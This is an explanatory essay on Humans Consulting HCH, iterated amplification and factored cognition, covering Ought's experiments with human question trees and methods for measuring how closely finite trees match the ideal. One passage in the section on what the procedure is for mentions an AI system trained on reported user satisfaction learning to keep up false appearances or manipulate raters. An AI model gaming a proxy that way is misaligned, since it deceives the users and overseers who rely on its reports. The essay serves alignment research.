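# Building finite versions of "Humans Consulting HCH" with real people, and measuring how well they perform

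## The unbounded procedure and why people try to approximate it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure for answering questions. A person receives a question and may ask copies of themselves other questions to help answer it. Each copy may consult further copies, without limit. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers use HCH to describe what a person would conclude with far more thinking time than anyone has, and as a target for training AI systems.

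Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short essay that he first posted in January 2016, gave the definition through a man called Hugh. Hugh has a question-answering machine. For any question Q, the machine returns exactly the answer that Hugh would give to Q if he had access to that same machine. The definition is circular but precise. Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which

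M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point: swap the machine for "Hugh using the machine" and no answer changes.

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems. An earlier version, which Adam Shimi quotes in *Epistemology of HCH*, used the term "considered judgment" for what a person would answer after a few days of reasoning, programming, experiment and conversation. The person would also have access to an oracle that instantly gives their own considered judgment on anything else. In a comment under Christiano's essay, Rafael Harth pointed out that this makes HCH a family of procedures that vary with the person and the time each copy gets, so giving Hugh an hour per question defines a different ideal from giving him a week.

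### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's essay, asked how anything ever gets done. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must every Hugh below him. This objection holds if Hugh passes his question on unchanged, because then nobody in the infinite chain works on it. A commenter called Vaniver instead described a Hugh who answers what he can and splits anything too complicated into subquestions. Vaniver's example was a mathematician who cannot prove a conjecture but could if he had certain lemmas.

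Suppose the conjecture is that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. Hugh does not see why, but he would know how to finish if he had three lemmas, so he hands each one to a copy:

- **A:** n³ − n is always even. The copy with this lemma asks for two more facts.
  - **Aa:** n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
  - **Ab:** Of any two consecutive whole numbers, one is even.
- **B:** n³ − n is always a multiple of 3. This copy also asks for two facts.
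  - **Ba:** n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
  - **Bb:** Of any three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3.
- **C:** A multiple of both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6. This copy proves the lemma unaided.

The four copies at the bottom answer without consulting anyone. The copy working on A then sees that the product contains an even factor and reports the lemma proved, the copy working on B does the same for 3, and Hugh puts the three lemmas together. Researchers call the structure a tree and each worker's turn on one question a node, so this tree has eight nodes. The copy who proves Ab doesn't need to know about n³ − n. Splitting a question into parts that people can answer without seeing the whole is called decomposition. One drawback is that two copies here prove the same factorisation, because copies on neighbouring branches do not talk to each other. Vaniver noted that the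 copies in a large tree might prove one lemma thousands of times.

Kennaway gave a condition under which the process stops. Hugh may ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, meaning that no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever. Every path down the tree then reaches a question that Hugh answers alone. If each copy also asks only finitely many questions, the whole tree is finite, and the answers are determined from the bottom up. Without such a condition, question A may depend on B, B on C, and C on A, and Christiano conceded that the definition then has more than one solution. To handle loops, Vaniver proposed sending each copy the list of questions above it so that it can notice when one repeats.

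Kennaway still doubted that anything was gained, since a tree that stops would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, but sooner. He is surely right about n³ − n. But the interesting questions would take Hugh several lifetimes alone, so speed determines whether he gets an answer at all. This reply works only if many short turns can add up to one long stretch of thought, which is the main point in dispute.

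### What the procedure is for

Training a system on a task requires some way to judge how well it is doing. This is possible when a program can score a game of Go or a person can label a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks that involve too much material for any one person to judge, such as setting economic policy or managing a large computer network. Waiting years for the outcome would make feedback very slow, so developers tend to use something they can measure instead. A system that maximises reported user satisfaction, for example, may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the users who fill in the ratings.

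Training a model to imitate a person avoids that problem, but a perfect imitation is no more capable than the original. HCH suggests training models to imitate only short pieces of a person's work, such as splitting a question or combining a few answers, and then connecting very many of those pieces. The resulting tree might be more capable than the person while keeping the person's judgment at every step. Andreas Stuhlmüller made this case in *Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk about the main project of Ought, a nonprofit that set out to test the idea with human workers. He argued that any bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. He called this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than a system rewarded only for results.

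Counting the hours of work shows the procedure's appeal. Ought's project page, also titled *Factored Cognition*, describes a scenario in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies who have 15 minutes each. No one works for more than 15 minutes, but if the copies can delegate just as freely, two levels of them put in about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year. Three levels put in about 250,000 hours, or more than a century of working years.

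### Iterated amplification

No one could pay for many levels of such a tree, because its size grows exponentially with depth. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting the tree's answers without running it. It alternates two steps. Amplification makes a worker more capable by letting it consult assistants, and distillation trains a model to give the amplified worker's answers directly. In the version that Christiano and colleagues implemented, a human expert H works with several copies of a model X, and one round goes as follows:

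1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion that would help.
2. X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number k.
3. H writes an answer to Q in the light of what X supplied.
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives H's answer when it receives Q directly.

The next round uses the improved X. A second model learns to predict H's own choices, so that the expert does not have to sit through every round. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to answer simple questions. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. If every distillation were perfect, X would match H working alone after one round and a tree n levels deep after n rounds, while needing only one run of one model. Christiano and colleagues describe the hoped-for result as approximating an "exponentially large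 team of copies of H". The trained model replaces the tree and need not reason the way the tree did.

This process would stop once X gave the same answers as H assisted by X, because training would have nothing left to change. X would then satisfy the fixed-point equation above, which links the process to HCH. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) therefore calls HCH the limit of iterated amplification by imitation, and adds that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

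Real training can at best aim for HCHᴾ, which Christiano's essay defined separately from HCH. HCHᴾ is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ, so P's errors enter at every level. The system cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano guessed that it would be less capable. He was more hopeful about a variant that uses reinforcement learning, in which the person scores outputs with the system's help instead of supplying them.

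Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model sees a rule that rearranges 64 items and has to predict where a given item ends up after k applications. The decomposition is to find where the item is after k/2 applications, then repeat the same question from that position. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the source of decompositions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable. But because a hand-written algorithm played the part of H throughout, the results provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

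### The factored cognition hypothesis

The approach therefore depends on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of a worker to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the choice between two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and a worker can estimate maintenance by looking up comparable projects. The person then has to weigh the answers, which requires value judgments as well as facts.

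They think the assumption is easier to meet than it looks, because a decomposition does not have to be efficient. If ten workers together do even 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no competing interests for a manager to reconcile.

Ought calls the general idea factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem through many small pieces of thinking, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this works for most hard problems. Ought asked whether such a system can match the ability of one person working over time on essentially all important tasks, and whether a large enough tree can then beat other systematic ways of solving problems.

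Stuhlmüller noted that a tree can run any algorithm, because workers can carry out the rules of a programming language one step at a time. So if a tree fails on a problem, it is because workers with 15 minutes each could not together find the right program. He expected trouble with problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook, where an ordinary reader draws on concepts built up over many earlier exercises, and with puzzles that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning. Hubinger has a similar worry about flashes of insight.

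In the comments on Christiano's essay, cousin_it proposed a tree of ten levels in which each person has one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity if messages could contain pointers, which are references to material too long to send whole. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it answered that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether an understanding that takes one person months to form can be spread across people who each have a day. The amount of labour is not in dispute, since the tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work.

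The hypothesis matters outside alignment too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that AI agents now need to split up and delegate ambitious tasks, and that existing methods for doing so rely on simple heuristics.

### Capability and the person's aims

In a later note on his talk, Stuhlmüller wrote that factored cognition is a research question and not an approach to alignment on its own. Whether the tree can do the work and whether that work still serves the person's aims are separate questions. Chi Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, likewise finds two distinct intuitions behind the programme, that HCH could solve any relevant task and that it would be corrigible, meaning that it would leave people in control and able to correct it. Hubinger also judges whether HCH is aligned separately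 from whether it is competitive, meaning that it performs as well as the alternatives at a similar cost.

Hubinger is hopeful about the person's aims because HCH consists entirely of humans, and its designers can control what those humans do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested the recursive acronym, doubts that this is enough. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* he uses the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces fluent Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. If the Chinese he produces is an order for a meal, the man cannot make it reflect his own tastes. In the same way, a large tree might understand things that no worker in it understands, and the workers then couldn't apply their good intentions to those things.

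The strength of this objection depends on the tree. In the n³ − n example, every copy understands the statement it is proving, so the objection has little force. A tree whose workers execute a program line by line is very close to Searle's room. Ought conceded that the harder cases tend to resemble the room. To scale far beyond what the overseer could tackle alone, people would in effect be specifying general algorithms for learning and reasoning with concepts, which Stuhlmüller thought harder to get right than his worked examples suggested. Christiano also observed that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have both a capable system and one that reflects their interests.

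### Three readings of an ideal that nobody can run

People who argue about HCH do not always mean the same thing by it. Shimi separated three uses.

Some treat HCH as a definition of considered judgment. They test it by checking whether it fits what we already believe about such judgment, for instance that it should not change without new information. Shimi's example of this approach is an argument that Joe Collman first made about debates between AI systems. Applied to HCH, the argument is that a public-spirited Hugh who receives a trivial question might reply with something far more valuable, such as a cure for a cancer, which would not be his considered answer to the question.

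Others treat HCH as an alignment scheme, or at least half of one. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew all the facts and had time to think. That proposal specifies a target but no way to build anything, whereas HCH has a structure that people can try to copy. This raises the questions of how closely they can copy it and what resources that would take. Shimi places Ought's experiments in this category and warns against judging them by what they reveal about whether HCH is aligned, because that is a premise of the experiments.

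Theorists also study HCH as a model of computation. They replace the human with a formal component and ask which problems the resulting system can solve. Abram Demski did this by treating HCH as a kind of probabilistic machine that can make queries about its own answers. This approach leaves out the human, whom nobody knows how to formalise.

HCH can never be run, on any reading of it. It requires unlimited copies of one person, and, as Harth noted, time would have to stop for each copy while the copies below finished their work. Nguyen calls it an "unattainable theoretical ideal point". Every experiment therefore tests an approximation, which may use different people instead of copies, a few levels instead of endless ones, or a model that imitates a person imperfectly. When an approximation fails, the idea may be wrong, or the workers may only have had too little time or poor instructions.

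## How a finite version is built

Anyone running an approximation of HCH has to decide how long each person works, what that person sees, whom they can ask and when the process stops. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* sets out the options, many of which come from Christiano. It uses H for a human worker who has 15 minutes to do a short task, and f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. Ought had in mind tasks that need far more than 15 minutes, such as working out how to invest $100,000 for the most social good, or writing a paper that substantially advances research on language processing.

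### One worker, a relay and a tree

The simplest procedure hands the task to one worker and returns whatever comes back:

f(x, n) = H(x)

However large n is, this solves only the problems that a person can solve in 15 minutes.

Iteration gives the task to n workers in turn. Each one sees the task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. For three workers the formula is

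f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which reads from the inside out. The first worker starts with a blank page and knows that two more people will follow. The next continues from those notes, and the last one has to give the answer. With a hundred workers this adds up to 25 hours of thinking, sketching and revising. Ought later built a web app called Relay that works this way. Each participant gets a strict limit, such as 10 minutes, on a workspace that may include a document, a spreadsheet or a code editor, and then leaves it to the next person.

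Iteration depends heavily on the notes. Each worker has to read them and still have time to add something, so the state of the whole problem must fit into what a person can absorb in a few minutes. The workers also have to wait for one another. Recursion eases both limits by letting each worker hand parts of the task to other workers, who can do the same:

f(x, n) = H(x, Hₙ)

Here Hₙ stands for all the further workers, who may make at most n calls in total. With no bound on n, this is HCH. Ought wanted a guarantee that for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work is enough. To get that guarantee, a designer has to specify exactly what the tree does when n is finite.

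### A multiplication as a tree

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Each worker sees a workspace with three parts: the question, a body that lists the subquestions so far with their answers, and the reply once the worker has sent it. Five workers could handle the multiplication like this:

| Worker | Question | Subquestions | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 351 × 5019 | 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 | 1,761,669 |
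| 2 | 300 × 5019 | 3 × 5019 | 1,505,700 |
| 3 | 50 × 5019 | 5 × 5019 | 250,950 |
| 4 | 3 × 5019 | none | 15,057 |
| 5 | 5 × 5019 | none | 25,095 |

Workers 2 and 3 only have to add zeros to the end of the answers they receive. Worker 1 adds their two replies, plus 5,019 for the remaining 1 in 351. Workers 4 and 5 never learn that their answers are part of a larger product. One person with a pencil would finish sooner, but the small numbers make it easy to see what goes wrong when real people act as the five workers.

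### What to do with a worker who is waiting

In HCH, answers to subquestions arrive instantly, but real workers take time. If worker 1's 15 minutes keep running while workers 2 to 5 work, the entire tree has to finish within 15 minutes, and there is little point in having subquestions. Ought considered three ways around this, each with a drawback.

The designer can pause worker 1's clock until the answers come in, but worker 1 can keep thinking while she waits. If she does the whole multiplication in her head, the experiment no longer tests whether short pieces of work are enough.

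Another option is to pause the clock and also replace the worker. One person asks the subquestions and leaves for good. When the answers arrive, a new person reads the workspace and carries on. This keeps every turn short, but it loses whatever the first person was thinking and did not write down. If she forgot to note that 1 × 5019 still has to be added, her replacement might add only the two answers and reply 1,756,650, which is 5,019 too low. Replacement also takes more turns. The multiplication takes eight instead of five, because workers 1, 2 and 3 each need a successor to read the answers.

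Finally, the designer can require worker 1 to say in advance how to combine the answers, for example "add them together, then add 5019". A simple program then combines them, so nobody has to wait. This works for arithmetic, but it is a bad fit for a question such as which of two transit systems to build, because a surprising cost estimate should prompt new questions, and by then no person is left to ask them.

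Ought preferred replacement, provided that workers can leave notes. Its trees therefore contain a little iteration at every question and depend on how well people write notes for strangers.

A finite version also needs a way to decide who works on what. The first version of Mosaic, Ought's app for building trees of questions, did not assign work to users. Ought planned to have a human manager do that, but found the job harder than expected. It then wrote a scheduler that keeps two people from working on the same workspace at once, spreads effort evenly across the top-level questions, and makes sure subquestions are answered before anyone returns to the question above them.

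### How a budget passes down the tree

A worker cannot see the rest of the tree, so the total limit n is no use to her. Ought therefore attaches a budget to each workspace, as Christiano had done in an earlier software implementation. A worker who asks a subquestion says how much of her budget it may use. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, which the system deducts from her budget.

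Suppose the multiplication starts with 10 turns. The first person uses one, reserves one for whoever does the adding, and allows up to four for each of the two subquestions. Each subquestion takes three turns, so two of the ten are left unused.

Budgets also deal with the looping questions that cause problems for the definition of HCH. If every subquestion must have a smaller whole-number budget than the question above it, the budgets provide the ordering that Richard Kennaway's condition requires. The tree then stops even if question A leads to B and B leads back to A, though it may stop at someone who has no budget left and doesn't know the answer.

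In Mosaic, the budget is an amount of time, which a user can spend working on a question or pass on with a subquestion. Ought also limited the number of characters that go into and out of a workspace. Short time limits and character limits of perhaps 400 both force people to split up the work, but the short time limits made people frantic. With either kind of budget, people have to agree on how to spend it. For example, a worker with time left over could check her answer or return the time for someone else to use, and Ought's participants had not settled on a rule.

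Splitting up a question makes it take much longer to answer. Ought reported that a tree takes at least one to two hours on reading-comprehension questions that one person answers in 5 to 10 minutes. To save time, it introduced "oracles", people with unlimited budgets and all the background information. They directly answer the subquestions that seem least informative, such as those a tree could clearly handle, and the other participants work on the rest. This shortcut is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the experimenters' judgment about which parts were easy.

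### Pointers to material that nobody can read whole

In the trees described so far, workers can pass information only as text that somebody has to read. Such a tree cannot sort a list of a million numbers or answer a question about a novel, because the first worker could not read either one in 15 minutes. Ought solves this with pointers, which refer to data without showing it.

A worker makes a pointer by putting part of a message in square brackets. If she asks "What is [300] × [5019]?", the next worker sees something like "What is #1 × #2?" That worker can open either pointer to see the number, or put it into a subquestion unopened. A worker can also have a long list, #1, sorted without reading any entries. She asks for #1 to be split into halves, gets back #2 and #3, then asks other people to sort each half and someone else to merge the results. A book can be represented as a few sentences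 followed by a pointer to the rest.

The data behind a pointer never changes, so a worker who wants a different list has to make a new one. Ought adopted this rule because it keeps the instructions simple. Workers are told to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked them. If they could alter shared data, they might affect people in distant parts of the tree who had never asked them anything, and it would be much less clear what a helpful worker should do.

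Pointers allow a tree to run any algorithm, because each worker needs to see only the data for their own step.

Pointers also make it easier to reuse work. The simplest kind of reuse is caching, in which the system saves each response and gives it again whenever the same situation comes up. In a large tree, this would keep the copies from proving the same lemma thousands of times. If a worker acts without opening a pointer, her action doesn't depend on what is behind it, so the system can reuse her response when the pointer leads to something else. For example, once someone has shown how to find the length of one list, the system can find the length of any list.

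Derek Elkins tested how much human work saved responses can replace in Affable, a command-line program he wrote for Ought. He answered questions about evaluating two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. His saved responses were enough to evaluate all future expressions automatically, including those whose evaluation never finishes. A finite number of human actions can therefore produce an unlimited amount of computation. However, Elkins already knew which algorithm he was teaching, so this did not test whether workers could find an algorithm themselves.

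### Follow-up questions and strong HCH

In an ordinary tree, each worker answers only once, so a person who gets an ambiguous answer has to start again with someone new. Christiano's strong HCH lets people continue a conversation with the same worker. The ordinary version is sometimes called weak HCH.

Ought describes the mechanism in terms of pointers to workers. A person first receives a pointer, @1, to a worker who has not seen anything yet. Sending a question to @1 returns an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the same worker after that exchange. The person can then send a follow-up to the worker at @2, who remembers the first question, or try a different wording on the worker at @1, who still has not seen any question. People can also pass pointers to one another, so a worker can consult someone a colleague has already briefed.

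A real person can't return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought again uses the workspace in place of the person. Different people handle the messages to a single pointer, and each reads the record of the conversation up to that point. They can't see what the previous person was thinking, so the record has to be good enough to put them in a roughly similar frame of mind.

Strong HCH also lets people avoid decomposition. A manager could give the whole problem to one worker and keep telling that worker to continue, which is just iteration. Experimenters who want to learn whether people can split up problems would have to discourage this.

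Conversations with the outside world need a further restriction. Many workers can look things up in an encyclopedia at the same time, but if they all talk to the same customer, they interfere with one another. Ought suggested giving workers access to the customer through a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes the pointer on loses access, and each message uses up the pointer and returns a new one.

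### Correcting work after the first answer

Working in any of these trees is demanding. A mistake by the top worker spoils the final answer, and an unnoticed mistake further down may spoil it too. The risk grows with the number of turns.

One way to ask less of each person is to let workers edit a workspace instead of only adding to it, with each worker responsible for one small change. But later workers see only the current version, while someone who did all the work alone would remember what the deleted text said and why it was wrong.

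Because edits still end when a worker sends the reply, Ought proposed persistent workspaces, which stay open afterwards. Each question begins with an empty answer, and the system keeps showing the workspace to new people, who either make a small improvement or pass. When someone changes a reply, the system marks the workspace that asked the question as stale, meaning that another person should review it. If someone rewords a subquestion, the workspace answering it becomes stale.

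Suppose worker 4 had replied 15,075 instead of 15,057. Worker 2 would have passed on 1,507,500, and the final answer would have been 1,763,469. In an ordinary tree, the error would be permanent. With persistent workspaces, a later visitor who spots the mistake can correct it. The correction marks the workspace for 300 × 5019 as stale, and when somebody updates that workspace, the top one becomes stale. Once somebody updates the top workspace too, three small edits have repaired the whole calculation.

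Persistence makes scheduling harder, because any workspace might now benefit from attention and no worker sees more than one workspace. Ought thought that cycling through them all might be enough in theory, though the order in which they are visited could matter a lot for efficiency. It was also unsure how budgets should work in this design. Its best guess was to give each subquestion a small budget at first and raise it later, marking the workspace as stale with each increase. Ought left open how far persistence would make up for a rising number of errors.

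### Letting workers inspect the tree

A tree could fail even if every worker acts sensibly given what they can see, because their work may not fit together and nobody sees enough to notice. Ought addresses this with a command called "reflect", which turns the entire tree of workspaces into data and gives the worker a pointer to it. The worker can then ask others to look for problems, such as two branches that rely on contradictory assumptions.

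If this record includes the workspaces above her own, she can also use it to find out what people want from her. For example, a worker who does not know whether to answer in miles or kilometres can have someone check what the answer is for.

But a large tree is too big for any one person to understand, so the workers have to study it piece by piece. If they are bad at solving complex problems that way, they will probably be bad at diagnosing a complex tree too. Ought recognised this as a possible bootstrapping problem. Reflection seems most likely to help when the fault is much simpler than the task, such as a mismatch of units.

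### Meta-execution

Even when the pieces are small, each step so far depends on how a person reacts to what they are shown. Nobody knows exactly what happens in that person's head, and some messages might badly mislead them. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, replaces each such reaction with its own tree.

Normally, a worker might see a question and decide which subquestion to ask. Under meta-execution, the system instead gives a separate tree of people a new task, in effect "What should a worker do in situation #1?" Pointers hide the details of the situation. In Ought's illustration, #1 is a question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3, and #2 is a word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5. The people in the second tree can open as many of these pointers as they need, and their joint answer becomes a single action in the original tree.

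*What does meta execution without indirection look like*, a question on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that the extra layer makes the tree start from the general question of what the agent should do next, rather than from the particular question someone wants answered.

This could let people plan a step carefully in advance, whereas reflection only lets them examine it afterwards. It may also let people safely analyse a message that would cause a person to malfunction if they read it whole, because each person sees only a fragment. However, it takes many more turns. If choosing each action took a tree of 50 turns, the eight-turn multiplication would take 400. People also still make every choice at the bottom of the tree, but these choices are about how to handle a situation and contribute to the original problem indirectly.

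### How large a useful tree might be

The ten-level tree that cousin_it and Christiano discussed, which Christiano thought might reach general relativity, gives a sense of scale. Everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, so the levels contain 1 person, 10 people, 100 people and so on, down to a billion:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111

At one day each, that is about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million person-years. At $100 a day it would cost roughly $111 billion.

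The time needed to get an answer depends on whether people ask their subquestions all at once or one at a time. If everyone can ask all ten at once, the answer could arrive in about ten days, because each path from top to bottom passes through only ten people. This requires a billion people to be available for the bottom level. If each person instead waits for one answer before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes the full 3 million years however many people are available.

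Experiments are far smaller. Seven early group sessions with Mosaic took about 50 hours of participants' time in total, less than the 11 days' work in the top two levels of this tree. A failure at that scale is weak evidence about what a billion-person tree could do.

The large tree is practical only if a model replaces whole branches at once, as in iterated amplification. If a model instead replaced nine in ten people individually, more than 300,000 person-years of human work would remain.

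### Christiano's versions with machines in the tree

Christiano's essay defines three versions of HCH that replace the imaginary copies with a machine. In each one, the machine's output depends on what a person would say after consulting it.

**HCHᴾ** is the version that uses a prediction algorithm P. Rafael Harth described a way to build it in stages. P first learns to predict the person working alone, and each later stage learns from the one before. Every stage needs its own training run, so developers can approach the full definition but never reach it.

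**max-HCHᴬ** is the reinforcement learning variant. An algorithm A, which learns to maximize a score, searches for the output the person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ.

**HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** uses a prediction market, in which people or programs bet on what the person will say after consulting the market, and the prices serve as a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, a contract might pay $1 if the person says yes, so a price of 70 cents would mean a 70% chance of a yes. At least some of the questions have to be put to a real person, because the person's answers settle the bets.

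The ceiling on HCHᴾ applies to all three, since none can be more capable than the predictor, the learner or the traders inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ can probably reach that ceiling and that the other two probably can't. In another version of the essay, he called the other two's prospects "much dicier". He gave no argument for the difference, but a chess example suggests one. A strong chess program predicting an average player's moves will produce average moves. If the player only has to judge the program's suggestions, the program can propose moves that the player would never have found. It can also propose moves that merely look good, so max-HCHᴬ depends heavily on how well the person can evaluate an answer with the machine's help.

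HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH itself, which would generally be more accurate. Max-HCHᴬ is also easy to confuse with a system that maximises the score HCH would give. Christiano thought such a system much more likely to choose good actions. But ordinary training methods have no feedback to work with, because nobody can run HCH to get its score. A person who consults an imperfect machine can be asked for a score.

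## How to measure closeness and competitiveness

A finite tree's fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match those of HCH, is hard to measure because nobody can run HCH. This hardly matters for 351 × 5019, because anyone can work out what HCH would reply, but the choice between two transit systems has no reference answer. The fidelity of a single node is easier to measure, because the comparison is with one real person, whom experimenters can ask.

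For whole trees, experimenters have to rely on proxies, all of which can mislead. They can check whether the answers stop changing as the budget grows, whether the answers agree with what the same person concludes after much longer thought, and whether they agree with an expert who had full access to the material. If a model stands in for a worker, experimenters can also check how accurately it predicts that worker's answers.

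### Whether the answers settle

The easiest check is to run the same question with 10 turns, then 100, then 1,000. If the answers at 100 and 1,000 turns are the same, more turns would probably not change the answer, and the tree may be close to its limit. This check needs no expert or answer key, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, gave people Fermi questions, which call for back-of-the-envelope estimates. One was about the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, which is 2,400 coins at 5.67 grams each, or about 30 pounds. Suppose everyone in a tree answering this question believes that a quarter weighs 10 grams. With five turns, someone may make an arithmetic error, and the tree may report 40 pounds or 70. With 50 turns, other workers catch such errors. With 500, the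 tree can average many separate attempts, and its answer settles at 53 pounds, about 75% too high.

The arithmetic of averaging shows why more work does not help. Suppose the tree averages n attempts. Each attempt has an error b that all of them share, plus an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average is then

b² + σ²/n

and a larger budget shrinks only the second term.

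Something similar happens with real people. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared lay people's ratings of news articles with those of journalists. When the lay raters did no research, it took more than 54 of them to equal two journalists. When each rater looked for evidence first, between 9 and 16 were enough, depending on the analysis.

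Language models have the same problem. The main finding of *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is that errors the models share on a question limit what combining their estimates can gain, even with rules that deal with arithmetic slips and copying. Each model breaks a Fermi question into factors and leaves the multiplication to a calculator. It then sees its teammates' estimates, but may use them only to fix a concrete mistake of its own.

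A settled answer can be wrong but still faithful to HCH. If Hugh also thinks a quarter weighs 10 grams and can't check, HCH would give 53 pounds too. A false plateau is more worrying for fidelity. A tree might give the same poor answer at 10 turns and at 100 because the approach that works, such as having some workers learn the relevant mathematics first, only becomes feasible at 1,000.

### The same person after longer thought

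HCH is meant to substitute for giving one person more time to think, so an obvious check is to compare the two. Hugh could spend a month on a question while a tree of people like him works on it in 15-minute turns. If their answers agreed, that would be good evidence that working in short turns can replace a long period of thought.

Disagreement is harder to interpret, because after a month Hugh may have learned things his copies didn't, or grown attached to his first idea. He also can't forget his earlier answers, so his quick and slow judgments are not independent. Each data point also takes a month to collect.

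Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, tried directly to collect data on how people's answers change with time, though without building a tree. They asked whether a machine can predict a person's slow judgment from a large number of quick ones, which are much easier to collect. Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, compares this to the distillation step of iterated amplification. The two problems are nearly the same in the early rounds, when the amplified worker is still little more than a person with some extra time.

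Evans and colleagues asked participants for the probability that a statement was true, then let them revise it twice. The Fermi questions asked which of two quantities was larger. Participants had 15 seconds for the first answer, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third, and they could not look anything up. The other task used statements by American politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Its stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and participants could search the web. The main experiment used volunteers because the team could not find a way to pay online workers that rewarded honest effort without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers.

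The team collected 18,577 judgments on the Fermi questions and 7,974 on the political statements. It then hid some of the slow judgments and tested how well various algorithms could predict them. The score is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual probability, averaged over all predictions, so lower is better:

| How the slow judgment was predicted | Fermi | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
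| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Same regression, with only 3% of slow judgments left for training | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The average judgment for true or for false statements | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The regression cut the error of blind guessing by 29% on the Fermi questions but by only 10% on the political ones. It did about as well as anything else the team tried, even though it didn't use the text of the question or the identity of the person answering. More complex neural networks did worse, and on the Fermi questions they barely improved on guessing 50%.

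Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unsuitable for studying the problem, although the regression still worked after losing almost all the slow judgments. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones by less than the team had hoped, so a method could do well by assuming that people would hardly change their minds. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the team could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from the wording which ones people find hard.

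Two of the researchers then tried to predict the slow judgments by hand. According to Ought, they found it very difficult and did about as well as the simple models, which suggests that the algorithms were not missing anything obvious. The project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time for what Ought considered little scientific gain. Ought paused the work until it could use data from its own trees.

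I would add a more basic problem with the timing.

Participants had at most 4¼ minutes for a Fermi question and 8 for a political one, less than a single 15-minute turn in one of Ought's trees. The project page's example of a slow judgment takes five hours. The data therefore cover changes of mind within the length of one turn, and provide almost no evidence about whether many turns combined can match a month of thought.

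### An expert who saw everything

Experimenters can ask someone who already has the knowledge instead of giving Hugh a month. The expert reads the whole contract or novel, each worker in the tree sees a few paragraphs, and the experimenters count how often the tree's answers match the expert's. This is quick to score. Sandwiching studies use the same kind of comparison to test whether non-experts with a model's help can match experts.

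Experts make mistakes, however, even in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers supplied by mathematicians. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI had people review 350 of these problems, it revised 135 and removed 12, an error rate of 42%. A tree that correctly solved one of the flawed problems could have been marked wrong.

An expert may also have different priorities from Hugh. If an engineer prefers the cheaper transit system but Hugh cares more about noise, the answer from a tree that is faithful to Hugh should differ from the engineer's. Agreement with an expert therefore mainly measures competence. It is a proxy for fidelity only on questions where Hugh, given enough time, would agree with the expert.

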